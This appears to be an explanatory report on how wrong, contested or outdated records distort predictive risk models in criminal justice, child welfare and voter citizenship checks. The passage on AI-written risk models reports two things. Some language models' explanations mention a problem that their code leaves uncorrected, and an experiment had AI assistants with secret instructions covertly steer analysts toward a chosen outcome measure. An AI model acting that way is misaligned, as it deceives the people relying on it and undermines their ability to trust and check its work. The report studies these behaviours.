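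The error can also run the other way. In Pennsylvania sentencing data, the researchers' own risk score appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk. About 1,000 uncaught reoffenders among some 31,600 white offenders could explain the whole discrepancy. That would mean about 7% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, on top of whatever share of Black reoffenders had. This seems quite possible for minor offences.

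Estimates of overall accuracy are just as sensitive to uncaught reoffending. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen reoffender higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. For white defendants, COMPAS has an AUC of 0.69 for predicting rearrest. If 5% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, its AUC for actual reoffending could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. If 12% had, which would make the two races' reoffending rates equal, it could be anywhere from 0.51, which is nearly useless, to 0.84, which is rather good. Arrest data cannot show where in that range the true value falls.

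### Rare traits

Errors matter more when the trait being checked for is rare. Suppose an election office checks 10 million registered voters against citizenship records, and 1,000 of them are not citizens. The check finds 900 of the 1,000 and wrongly flags 3,000 citizens. It classifies 99.97% of voters correctly, but only 900 of the 3,900 people it flags are non-citizens, so its precision is 23%.

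The accuracy figure is nearly worthless here, since a check that flagged nobody would score 99.99%. Precision depends on the base rate, π, as well as on the two error rates:

precision = (1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

In the example, β is 10% and α is only 0.03%, but α applies to almost 10 million citizens, while 1 − β applies to just a thousand people. The same check would perform very differently in other populations.

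| Non-citizens among 10 million people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 3,000 | 23% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | about 3,000 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | about 2,970 | 97% |

An agency that tested its check on a list with many non-citizens, such as visa applicants, could therefore get excellent results and then find that the check performs far worse on the electoral roll. To reach 90% precision on the roll, it would have to cut its wrong flags from 3,000 to 100, or one per 100,000 citizens.

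Even with a precision of 23%, the check is useful, because a flagged voter is over two thousand times as likely to be a non-citizen as a voter picked at random. A flag is a good reason to look at better evidence, but not enough to cancel a registration, since more than three in four of the people affected would be citizens. The errors would also fall disproportionately on naturalised citizens, whose old entries may still list them as foreign. If all 3,000 wrongly flagged citizens were among half a million naturalised citizens, the wrong-flag rate in that group would be 0.6%, twenty times the average.

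The same arithmetic applies to the child-welfare model in Galdon Clavell and Magaard's audit. About 3 in 1,000 children are separated from their families, and the model suggests alerts for the 5% with the highest scores. Its developers reported an AUC of 0.94, but at the alert threshold it detected 73% of the children who were later separated. Out of 100,000 children, about 300 would be separated, and the 5,000 alerts would include about 219 of them. Roughly 96% of the alerts would be for children whom the agency did not later separate.

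That may be acceptable if an alert leads to an offer of help. Galdon Clavell and Magaard worry more about the opposite mistake, in which a caseworker hears that the model is "94 percent accurate" and sets aside a child who has no alert. The AUC of 0.94 mostly reflects how well the model gives low scores to the great majority of children, who were never close to separation, and does not mean that the model is right 94 percent of the time.

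A low base rate also makes the labels a model learns from less reliable. Suppose 3 in 1,000 people commit some kind of fraud, officials miss a fifth of it, and they wrongly record it for 1% of honest people. Out of 100,000 files, 240 would be correctly labelled as fraud and 997 wrongly. About four in five of the model's examples of fraud would then be honest people, and the model would learn in large part to recognise people whom officials are likely to misjudge.

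### When more information makes a model worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, by Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel, shows that giving a model every available variable can be a mistake when the labels have systematic errors. Developers often do this because they assume that unhelpful variables will not affect its predictions. An extra variable will generally improve predictions of the record, but it may do so by helping the model predict the errors.

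The main example is arrest. Two people of the same age might each have three past arrests, one person in a heavily policed district and the other in a lightly policed one. The person from the lightly policed district has probably committed more crime, because police there catch a smaller share of offences. If where people live has little effect on how they behave, that person is also more likely to offend again. But the person from the heavily policed district may still be more likely to be arrested again. If so, a model that uses district as an input will predict arrests correctly but rank the two people in the wrong order by their risk of offending.

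They also prove a general result. Let G be the amount by which the extra variable reduces the model's squared error in predicting the record. Let C be the average covariance between the larger model's predictions and the true outcome, among people who are alike on all the other variables. Adding the variable then changes the squared error in predicting the truth by

G − 2C

If the labels are correct, C equals G, and the error falls by G. If the labels are wrong in a way that the variable helps to predict, C can be much smaller than G. If C is less than half of G, adding the variable increases the error. In the simplest case, where the variable enters the model linearly, this happens whenever the variable is related to the record but is either unrelated to the truth or related to it in the opposite direction.

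Denise's case fits the last description. Suppose half of all claimants are recent movers, and the model has no other information. If its inputs include whether a claimant has recently moved, it predicts a fraud rate of 8.75% for movers and 4.95% for everyone else. Without that input, it predicts 6.85% for everybody. The true rate is 5% in both groups. Adding the input makes the predictions almost exactly right for settled claimants but much worse for movers, and the average squared distance from the true rate roughly doubles. The model without the input still overestimates fraud, but by the same amount for both groups.

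Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets, one of which covered 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody has a record of true offending, they simulated it under a range of assumptions about how offending varied between areas. The smaller model predicted simulated offending better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than similar people arrested elsewhere, while the larger model did better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

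This study therefore shows that whether developers should leave out the neighbourhood depends on a fact about crime that arrest data do not contain. Someone has to make an assumption about that fact, and a developer who includes every variable has made one without noticing.

The other study, by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, had a measure closer to the truth than the record its models were trained to predict. American health systems offer extra care to patients with complex needs, and some choose them with a model that predicts medical costs. Costs understate the needs of Black patients, who tend to get less treatment than equally sick white patients. Using data modelled on real patients' records, the researchers trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 variables, including demographics and past costs, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. As the closer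 measure of need, the researchers counted how many of the selected patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

The model with 128 variables found more of these patients at every programme size tested, and it also selected more Black patients. Past costs predict future costs well, and they lead the model towards people who get a lot of care. The test has a weakness because its data on diseases also comes from medical records. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that poor care and barriers to access leave some groups underdiagnosed, so the gain for Black patients could be larger than it appears.

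Leaving out a variable removes its influence only if the remaining variables do not contain the same information. The developers of the Latin American child-welfare model excluded indigenous status, yet indigenous children still received higher predicted risks than other children. A model without a "recent move" variable could likewise detect moves from a new postcode or landlord.

Where a better label exists, switching to it is the more direct remedy. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* compared Black and white patients whom models had classed as high-risk. The two groups differed significantly in their underlying characteristics when the models predicted total costs, but not when they predicted active chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, differences remained whichever label the models predicted.

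### Labels that are accurate and still mislead

The problems so far have come from a gap between the recorded outcome and the true one, which Guerdan and colleagues call outcome measurement error. They distinguish errors that are purely random, errors whose rate depends only on the true outcome, as when α and β are constant, and errors that also depend on who the person is, as with the movers. Outcome measurement error is one of five ways a label can fail in their taxonomy. The other four arise when an official's decision affects the outcome or whether anyone observes it, and they can occur even if every entry in the file is correct.

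An intervention effect can make accurate records misleading. Suppose a child-welfare office wants to know which families will come back to its attention if it does nothing. Among 1,000 families in serious trouble, 40% would return without help. In the past, staff recognised the danger and helped 800 of them, which cut the rate for those families to 10%. The files then show 80 returns among the 800 and 80 among the other 200, or 16% overall. Another 1,000 families had a milder problem, got no help, and returned at a rate of 20%. A model trained on these files will rank the milder cases as more urgent because help lowered the return rate for the serious ones, and more effective help would have lowered it further.

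Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for some people. A court can learn whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if it grants bail. Suppose it releases 700 defendants out of 1,000, and a model predicts correctly for 630 of them, a measured accuracy of 90%. If the model predicted that all 300 detained defendants would reoffend, but 200 of them would not have, its true accuracy across all 1,000 is 73%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that measured accuracy may be overstated in this way, and in the cases that matter most.

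Selection bias makes this worse, because courts do not release people at random. If they rarely granted bail to some group, the model has few examples from that group and will probably predict less well for its members. The audited child-welfare model is an extreme case. Its developers excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children without information on their parents, from both training and testing, but the system scores these children every month.

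Confounding is the hardest of the five to deal with. It occurs when an official acts on something that affects the outcome but is not in the file. For example, a social worker may hear fear in a child's voice on the telephone and send someone round, even though the family's file could look just like that of a family she left alone.

This undermines the standard remedy for intervention effects, which is to train the model only on people who received no intervention. In the example above, the model would learn from the 200 troubled families whom nobody helped, whose 40% return rate is the right answer. The remedy works if those 200 resemble the other 800. If staff left them alone because they sounded calm on the telephone, their return rate will understate how often the other 800 would have returned without help.

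Developers now often ask AI models to write this kind of code. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tested whether the models notice that past decisions have affected the outcomes. The study asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build risk models for child welfare, health care and job training. Each request included a description of the data and a few sample rows. In every case the sensible target was what would happen without the intervention. Another AI model graded the answers without running the code, and one of the researchers checked a sample of the grades.

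Without a hint in the request, the six older models never chose a suitable method for child welfare or health care. The five newer models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did so in 23% of their child-welfare answers and 2% of their health-care answers. Their rate for job training was 78%, possibly because that dataset is a classic in research on cause and effect. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare answers, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code didn't correct for it.

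A plain description of how past decisions affected the outcomes fixed most of this. With that description, the newer models chose a suitable method in 448 of 450 answers, even though the request did not spell out the target. An analyst who did not know this history, or did not think to mention it, would probably have received a model of the wrong target. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which each expert analyst's AI assistant had secret, randomly assigned instructions to favour one outcome measure, and 92% of the analysts adopted it.

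The models' answers disclosed less about confounding. When the request told them to train only on people who had received no intervention, the newer models always did so, but only 21% of those answers named any assumption the method depends on. A child-welfare office that relied on one of the other answers would get no warning that its own model had learned mainly from families who sounded calm on the telephone.

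## What if the record is a disputed judgement about a person?

A contested entry is one whose truth the person concerned disputes, or which rests on an official's disputed judgement. A payslip can settle what Denise earned, but it is harder to settle whether she tried to cheat the benefits department. The word "fraud" in her file is an official's conclusion, and she disagrees with it. Police forces, courts and child-protection agencies make many contested entries, and developers use them as labels because they have nothing better. For example, agencies can list the cases in which somebody decided that a child had been neglected, but not all the children who have been.

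### What a label leaves out

Suppose a neighbour tells a child-protection agency in New York that a father hits his son. The caseworker's file may contain the neighbour's account, the father's denial and a doctor's note that the boy's bruise could have come from a fall. If the caseworker upholds the report, the data used to train a later model records the case only as a 1.

The 1 doesn't show how much evidence the caseworker needed. Until the end of 2021, New York caseworkers could uphold a report on "some credible evidence", even if the evidence against it was stronger. Since January 2022 they have had to find that abuse or neglect was more likely than not. A caseworker who thought there was a 30% chance that the father hit his son could have upheld the report in December 2021 but not in January 2022. A model trained on both years would treat all the upheld reports alike.

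Other American records have similar gaps between the entry and the fact.

| Entry | Who decides | Evidence needed | What can happen later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantiated (upheld) report of abuse or neglect | Caseworker | Varies by state, often that it is more likely than not | The parent wins an appeal |
| Removal of a child | Judge, sometimes after an emergency removal | Varies by state and stage of the case | The child goes home within days |
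| Arrest | Police officer | Probable cause, well short of proof | Prosecutors drop the charge |
| Listing in a gang database | Police officer | Signs such as tattoos, clothing or company | The police delete the listing |

None of the later events changes a label in a dataset that developers copied beforehand.

Sometimes the judgement was based on little evidence. In 2024 the US Justice Department found that Arizona's child-protection agency had discriminated against parents with disabilities. In one case the agency's concerns about a mother came from stereotypes and speculation, not from anything specific she had done. Walter (2026), in *Moms of Black Newborns Often Flagged to Police Over Drug Use Claims*, counted 14,000 cases in which child-welfare officials referred Black families to the police over allegations they had not confirmed. Many of these cases began with an unreliable hospital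 drug test.

Disputing an allegation may raise a parent's risk score. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) cites research that found some child-welfare tools use a family's cooperativeness with caseworkers to predict maltreatment. A mother who thinks the allegation is false and refuses to let the caseworker in could therefore be rated more dangerous.

### New Zealand's model of substantiated abuse

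In 2012 a team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan built a model for the New Zealand government that covered young children whose families claimed benefits. It predicted whether the child-protection agency would substantiate maltreatment by the child's fifth birthday. Among the 10% of children with the highest scores, 48% had a substantiated finding by that age.

The social work researcher Philip Gillingham objected that "substantiated" was too broad, because New Zealand caseworkers also used it for children they thought were at risk and for the brothers and sisters of an abused child. If so, fewer than 48% of the high-scoring children had a record of actual abuse. But abuse that nobody reported left no entry, so the share of these children who had been abused could also have been higher than 48%. Both the false-entry rate and the missed-entry rate were unknown.

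The government never used the model on live cases. In 2015 the responsible minister, Anne Tolley, stopped a planned study in which officials would have scored newborn babies, then tracked them without intervening to see how accurate the scores were.

### How the Allegheny Family Screening Tool works

Vaithianathan's next team built a tool for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county has used it since August 2016, longer than any other American agency has used such a tool, and has published a lot about it.

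The process starts when someone calls the county's child-welfare hotline. State law requires the county to investigate every allegation of abuse, but it can choose whether to investigate other reports, which mostly concern neglect. The tool helps with that choice. After the call screener enters the details, the software collects records about everyone named in the report, including earlier child-welfare reports, stays in the county jail, juvenile probation and use of public mental health services. It then estimates, for each child, the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates.

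The software converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers a twentieth of the past cases used to test the model, so a score of 20 puts a child among the 5% with the highest predicted risk. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, notes that even among children with the top score, courts remove fewer than half.

The screener sees one result for the whole household, based on the child with the highest score. According to Allegheny County DHS (2024), the county's human services department, if that score is 18 or more and the household has a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk" label instead of a number. The software selects an investigation by default, though a supervisor can override it. If the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is not to investigate. In all other cases the screener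 sees the number and decides. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

The target has changed once. In the first version, one model predicted removal and a second predicted whether somebody would report the child again if the county did not investigate. Screeners saw whichever score was higher. The developers dropped the second model in late 2018, and *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons. A child could get a high score because separated parents kept reporting each other in a custody dispute. Black children were also most over-represented at the reporting stage, so a model of future reports would score them higher. And when the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the second model added nothing to the first.

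These are good reasons, but the resulting target depends more on the county's own work. Critics had asked whether the tool simply predicts what the child-welfare system will do. Allegheny County DHS answered in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) that repeat reports come from the community, and that a judge decides on removals after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. Only the point about removals applies to the current tool. It has some force, since a judge can refuse a removal. But judges see only the families that the county brings to court, and much of the evidence comes from the county's caseworkers.

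How often agencies remove children from their homes also depends on where the children live. Philadelphia City Council's *Special Committee on Child Separations in Philadelphia* (2022) reported that Philadelphia, in the same state, removed 8.5 of every 1,000 children in 2017. That was three times New York City's rate and four times Chicago's, and the committee found no evidence that children in Philadelphia were safer. Greater poverty may explain part of the gap but seems unlikely to explain all of it. If it doesn't, a model trained on Philadelphia's records would give some families high scores because they live under a stricter agency.

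The county still uses the tool, now in its third version. Allegheny County DHS's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". An older DHS page described the score as predicting future involvement in child welfare. The older wording was more accurate, because the model learned from removals and has no direct information about harm.

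### Which records raise the score

Some of the records that raise a family's score are themselves contested. The tool counts whether a parent has ever been in the county jail, regardless of the charge or whether they were convicted. The ACLU obtained the county's data on reports from 2010 to 2014, along with the weights of the version in use in 2021. In those data, 65% of reports about households with a Black member involved a parent who had been in the jail, compared with 40% of other reports. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27% and 9%.

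Earlier allegations also count, including those that investigators rejected. The county's *Frequently-Asked Questions* defends this by saying that past reports predict removal whether or not anyone substantiated them. The tool can use a report until the county deletes it, which takes at least a year and 120 days for an unfounded report. Until then, a report against a mother whom investigators cleared may raise her score the next time someone calls about her.

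The ACLU retrained the model without the variables that record whether people had ever been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for public benefits. Its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, so the county could stop using these entries with almost no loss of accuracy, at least as the county measures it. But removing them would narrow the racial gap only modestly. Among reports naming five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47% of those about Black households and 30% of the others. Without the variables, the gap narrowed from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6. Other variables probably carry much of the same information.

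Showing one result per household matters more. The ACLU gives the example of three children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The call was about the low-scoring five-year-old, but the screener sees a high-risk family because of the teenager's score. Under this policy, 33% of Black households and 20% of other households get the high-risk label. When the system scored children individually, the two groups had similar score distributions except at the very top and bottom. Household size does not explain the difference, since Black households score higher on average than other households of the same size.

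Parents have little chance to object. An Associated Press investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center, found that families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores.

### Do removals measure harm?

The developers knew that removals might reflect the agency's behaviour more than children's safety, so they compared the scores with injuries recorded by the hospital that treats most of the county's children. As a check, Vaithianathan and colleagues also looked at cancer, which maltreatment does not cause. The table compares the odds of each kind of hospital visit after a high-risk report with the odds after other reports. A value of 1 means no difference.

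| Hospital visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The scores clearly have some connection with injury. This evidence is better than what most developers of such tools offer because it comes from outside the child-welfare system. However, it is weaker for Black children, and the cancer check is less reassuring than the developers suggest. They report no strong correlation overall, but among children who are not Black, a high-risk report was associated with a larger increase in cancer than in abusive injuries. That estimate is imprecise because cancer is rare (95% interval 1.16 to 2.43), but it suggests that high-scoring families differ in ways unrelated to abuse, perhaps in their general health or in how often they use that hospital.

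"Injury from abuse" is also partly a doctor's judgement. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), written by two of the tool's developers and a colleague, cites studies in which doctors were more likely to report possible abuse if the child was Black and more likely to miss it if the child was White. Checking removals against such diagnoses therefore means comparing one disputed record with another.

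Evaluations of the tool in use have mostly relied on the agency's own records. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the agency took further action, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports* notes that, by this measure, accuracy rose for the children the county investigated and may have fallen slightly for the others.

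The same researchers later found that gaps between Black and White children shrank after the county introduced the tool. The county's summary, Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), reports reductions of 32% for investigations, 92% for opening a case and 100% for removals. Only the reduction for opening a case was statistically significant, so the gap in removals may not have disappeared.

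Rittenhouse and colleagues, who had more data, found that before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a White child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. The overall gap later widened again, but the improvement lasted among high-risk reports, where the software selects an investigation by default. The gap in removals within three months fell by about half, although the evidence for that is weaker.

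The researchers also checked whether the county was missing fewer children in danger. They counted a case as missed if the county did not investigate a report and a child entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving White children, and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. The researchers acknowledge in an endnote that this measure treats every removal as proof of maltreatment, which it may not be. They argue that the change over time is still informative because the tool is unlikely to have changed how often removals are mistaken.

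That is a reasonable defence of the comparison between years, but it does not account for children whose mistreatment is never discovered. If the county ignores a report and nobody calls again, the child will probably stay at home, and the study will not count a missed case, however bad the mistreatment is.

The best evidence that such tools can help children comes from Larimer County, Colorado, where researchers randomly varied whether staff saw the scores from a similar tool. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, showing the scores reduced the number of children admitted to hospital with injuries. Because the trial measured injuries, it did not have to treat removals as correct. A score can evidently be useful even if the tool was trained on a doubtful label. However, the result may not carry over to Pittsburgh, because few families in Larimer County are Black.

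Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Oregon stopped using a similar algorithm and California abandoned plans for one, partly over concerns about race. WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station, carried a report that the Justice Department was taking an interest in the Allegheny County tool.

### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Critics usually worry that risk scores based on arrests exaggerate the risk of Black defendants. For violent crime, the evidence is less one-sided.

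In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, and police had recorded each person as Black or White. The data include crimes that never led to an arrest, so the researchers could calculate the share of crimes that did. If the trait is having committed a violent crime, that share is 1 − β.

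Within the same state, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested White offenders at higher rates for robbery and assault. A model trained on those arrests could underestimate the risk posed by Black offenders compared with White ones.

Much of the difference came from location. Police forces that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders had lower arrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious violence when the victims are Black, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Under the first explanation, the low arrest rate would result from discrimination against victims.

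The finding covers only violent crimes that the police knew about, so it does not show that arrest is a neutral measure. For drug and traffic offences, where officers go looking for offenders, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. Even for violent crime, the estimated effect of race changed direction depending on which incidents the researchers included. They also describe a study by Brendan Lantz and Marin Wenger, which found that when Black and White people committed a crime together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Comparing people involved in the same crime removes differences between places that could hide unequal treatment in the national figures.

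The data also cannot show how often police arrest the wrong person. Each record starts from a crime and notes whether an arrest followed, so the arrest of an innocent person looks the same as the arrest of the culprit. The comparison therefore measures how many entries are missing, but not how many are false.

Developers who need a label from criminal records are probably still better off using arrests for violent crime than all arrests. But arrest rates varied widely by place and type of offence, and a model will underestimate the risk of people whose crimes seldom lead to arrest. Fogliato and colleagues give sex offenders as an example.

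### Gang databases

An arrest record at least refers to a particular event, while a listing in a gang database often reflects an officer's impression of someone's clothes, tattoos and friends. Officers could add a person to CalGang, a database that police forces across California share, if the person met two criteria from a list that included wearing gang clothing and being seen with gang members.

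In 2016 California's state auditor checked the gang database listings of 100 people from four police agencies and found inadequate support for 13 of them. The database also contained 42 people who, by their recorded dates of birth, were less than a year old when police added them, including 28 recorded as having admitted to being gang members. Those dates are presumably typing errors and easy to find. The 13 unsupported listings are more worrying because they look like any others, and the auditor had to check the police files to find that the evidence was missing.

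In 2020 prosecutors charged Los Angeles police officers with falsifying records to present people as gang members, and California's attorney general barred other police forces from using that department's entries in CalGang. The ban would not have changed any model already trained on those entries.

A mistake can also spread, because one of the criteria is associating with someone already listed. If police wrongly list a teenager, each friend who walks home with him meets that criterion, and an officer needs only one more, such as a blue shirt, to list the friend too.

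### How a flag creates the next label

Predictive tools can spread mistakes in a similar way, because an agency usually learns what happened only in the cases it investigates. Suppose a child-protection agency gets 1,000 reports a year from the north of a city and 1,000 from the south. In each district, 100 of the reports concern a seriously neglected child. The agency can investigate only 1,000 of the 2,000 reports. For simplicity, suppose also that it always recognises neglect when it investigates.

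In the first year it happens to investigate 600 reports from the north and 400 from the south, chosen at random within each district. It then trains a model that treats every report without a finding of neglect as harmless. Each year it moves 100 investigations to the district with the higher predicted risk.

| Year | Investigations, north / south | Findings of neglect, north / south | Predicted risk, north / south |
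|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 / 400 | 60 / 40 | 6% / 4% |
| 2 | 700 / 300 | 70 / 30 | 7% / 3% |
| 3 | 800 / 200 | 80 / 20 | 8% / 2% |

By the third year, the records show four times as much neglect in the north as in the south, although the true rates are the same. The agency misses 80 neglected children in the south and 20 in the north. It has no obvious reason to suspect a problem, since it finds 100 neglected children every year and the model's predictions keep coming true.

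Allegheny County's developers avoided this mistake. They had 82,211 records of children in past reports, but trained and tested the second version only on the 45,801 in which the county had investigated. Doing the same in the example would give 60 findings out of 600 in the north and 40 out of 400 in the south, or 10% in both.

This works in the example because the agency chose at random, but real screeners try to pick the worst cases. Suppose screeners in the south, who can order fewer investigations, choose more carefully, so that the 400 reports they pick include 70 of the 100 neglected children, while the 600 picked in the north include 80. The rates among investigated families are then 17.5% in the south and 13.3% in the north, and the model will wrongly rate the south as more dangerous. If the data omit the details the screeners used, the developers cannot correct for this.

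The ACLU warns of a feedback loop in Allegheny County, since the tool influences which families the county investigates and therefore which children courts remove. The loop could not have affected the labels used to train the tool's second version, because they came from reports made before August 2014, with outcomes up to July 2016, the month before the county began using the tool. But it does affect any evaluation that judges the tool by later removals, and it would affect a new version trained on recent cases.

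Family histories create another feedback loop, which does not depend on retraining. When a high score leads to an investigation, the investigation becomes part of the family's record and may raise the score after the next call. Two families who live the same way can receive increasingly different scores over several years because a screener investigated one of them first.

The strength of such loops depends on how closely staff follow the scores. In an early study, supervisors in Allegheny County overrode about a quarter of the default investigations. During the first year, a technical fault made the software display some wrong scores. The county's research review reports that screeners' decisions matched the correct scores, which they had not seen, better than the displayed ones. The screeners had evidently noticed things about the families that the faulty scores did not reflect. *How Do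 (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores and seldom changed a decision to match a score. The caseworkers complained that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and had too little information about the family's circumstances.

These habits weaken the feedback, but the agency still cannot see what it is missing. To find out, it would have to investigate some low-scoring reports at random, just as the British benefits department reviews randomly chosen payment requests alongside the risky ones. Reviewing a few more payment requests is a small burden, but a random child-protection investigation means sending a caseworker to question parents and children whom the agency would otherwise have left alone.

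## What happens when the record was right once but is out of date?

A stale record is an entry that was right when made but has since become wrong. Suppose a woman moves from Argentina to Texas on a work visa and gets a Social Security number, and an official correctly records her as a noncitizen. Ten years later she becomes an American citizen and registers to vote, but nobody updates the entry. A computer that compares it with the voter roll will wrongly flag her as a noncitizen registered to vote.

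The number of stale entries at any time depends on how many people change status and how long their records take to catch up:

stale entries = changes per year × average delay in years

If 800,000 people a year become citizens and their records take five years on average to be updated, four million records are wrong at any moment. Nearly all errors of this kind list citizens as non-citizens, since many foreigners become Americans and very few Americans give up their citizenship. The people wrongly listed as non-citizens are all naturalised citizens, so a check for non-citizens will keep flagging them.

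### How SAVE checks a voter

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is a service of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS). For years, agencies used it mostly to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. Officials had to look people up one at a time, for a fee, using each person's DHS identification number. Election offices had little use for it, because voter registration forms do not ask for that number.

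In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to citizenship data, and the new version of SAVE went live in May. A federal judge later ruled the overhaul unlawful, though another judge restored access for four states. The ruling, Sooknanan (2026), in *Memorandum Opinion*, describes three main changes. SAVE now covers people who were citizens from birth, it can search by Social Security number, and states can upload whole lists of voters. A check works as follows:

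1. The state uploads each voter's name, date of birth and Social Security number, or just the last four digits.
2. SAVE searches Social Security's master file. The file returns whether the details match and usually a citizenship code, such as "A" for a citizen or "B" for a legal immigrant who may work.
3. If the code shows a citizen, the search ends there.
4. If the code suggests a foreigner, and either the state or Social Security has supplied a DHS number, SAVE searches other federal databases. Staff then review the results by hand.
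5. If there is no DHS number, the search ends and SAVE asks the state for one, which the state probably does not have.

The standard agreement tells states to ask for proof of citizenship from any voter whom SAVE does not confirm as a citizen.

The fourth step is the chance to catch a stale code, but it depends on finding the right DHS number. DHS grants citizenship to immigrants, so its own files hold some of the most accurate information on who has naturalised. According to a joint investigation by ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, a federal official told Missouri that SAVE could not search those files without the number. DHS therefore had no reliable way to look up the correct information it held on many naturalised voters.

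Matching people by the last four digits of a Social Security number can also link them to someone else's record. ProPublica quotes a former Social Security official who worried that SAVE could confuse a Jane Smith who is a citizen with one who is not.

### Social Security's citizenship entries

Naturalised citizens do not have to tell Social Security about their new status until they ask for a replacement card or claim a benefit. Someone who gets a Social Security number at 25, naturalises at 35 and retires at 65 could be on file as a foreigner for 30 years after becoming a citizen.

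The government knew about this before states began checking their rolls. In 2006 Social Security's inspector general estimated that the file listed about 3.3 million foreign-born citizens as non-citizens. In internal documents from 2025, cited by Sooknanan, DHS warned that "shortfalls in data accuracy" could produce false results.

In October 2026 the Social Security Administration announced in *Social Security Corrects Tens of Millions of Files* (2026) that it had filled in about 25 million missing citizenship entries with data from SAVE and added 17 million missing dates of death. It was still correcting another 8.5 million citizenship entries that were inaccurate.

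The 8.5 million inaccurate entries are only about 2% of the file's nearly 390 million records. But if half of those entries still list living naturalised citizens as foreign, they misclassify about one in six of the country's roughly 25 million naturalised citizens.

The clean-up should prevent many wrong flags, but it also makes the two systems less independent, because SAVE takes citizenship codes from Social Security, which now takes citizenship data from SAVE. This does no harm when a new entry comes from a naturalisation record or a passport, but a wrong match will put the same mistake in both systems, and comparing them will not reveal it. The announcement gives no error rate for the new entries. Robles (2026) reports in *SSA ‘corrects’ millions of Social Security Number database files* that at least one group has raised concerns about the work.

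After a single clean-up, stale entries will build up again unless Social Security promptly learns of each new naturalisation.

### What the checks found

By the time of The Texas Tribune's investigation with ProPublica, at least seven states with about 35 million registered voters had published their SAVE results. SAVE had flagged roughly 4,200 of those voters, about 0.01%, as non-citizens, and many of the flags were wrong. The table combines the investigation's figures with a later Texas result from Contreras (2026), *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting*.

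| Place | Flagged at first | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Texas (over 18 million voters) | 2,724 | Nearly 600 confirmed as citizens, 117 referred for investigation |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 proved they were citizens, 14 had marked on their forms that they were not |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 33 still on the list after a federal correction |
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 133 still on the list after a federal correction |

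The Texas figures show how much a measured error rate depends on who looks for errors. In October 2025 the state sent its list to the counties without checking it against records at the Department of Public Safety (DPS), which keeps copies of the documents people show when they apply for driving licences. The counties wrote to voters and cancelled the registrations of many who did not reply within 30 days. An early survey of 97 counties found that just over 5% of flagged voters had proved to be citizens. That figure left out citizens who never answered the letter, unless their county had asked DPS about them.

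The state eventually asked DPS for its records in May 2026. If the nearly 600 confirmed citizens were all on the original list, at least 22% of the flags were wrong. The share could be far higher, since most of the other 2,000 or so people were neither confirmed as citizens nor referred for investigation. The Texas Tribune reported that state officials told counties that summer to reinstate voters whose citizenship DPS had confirmed.

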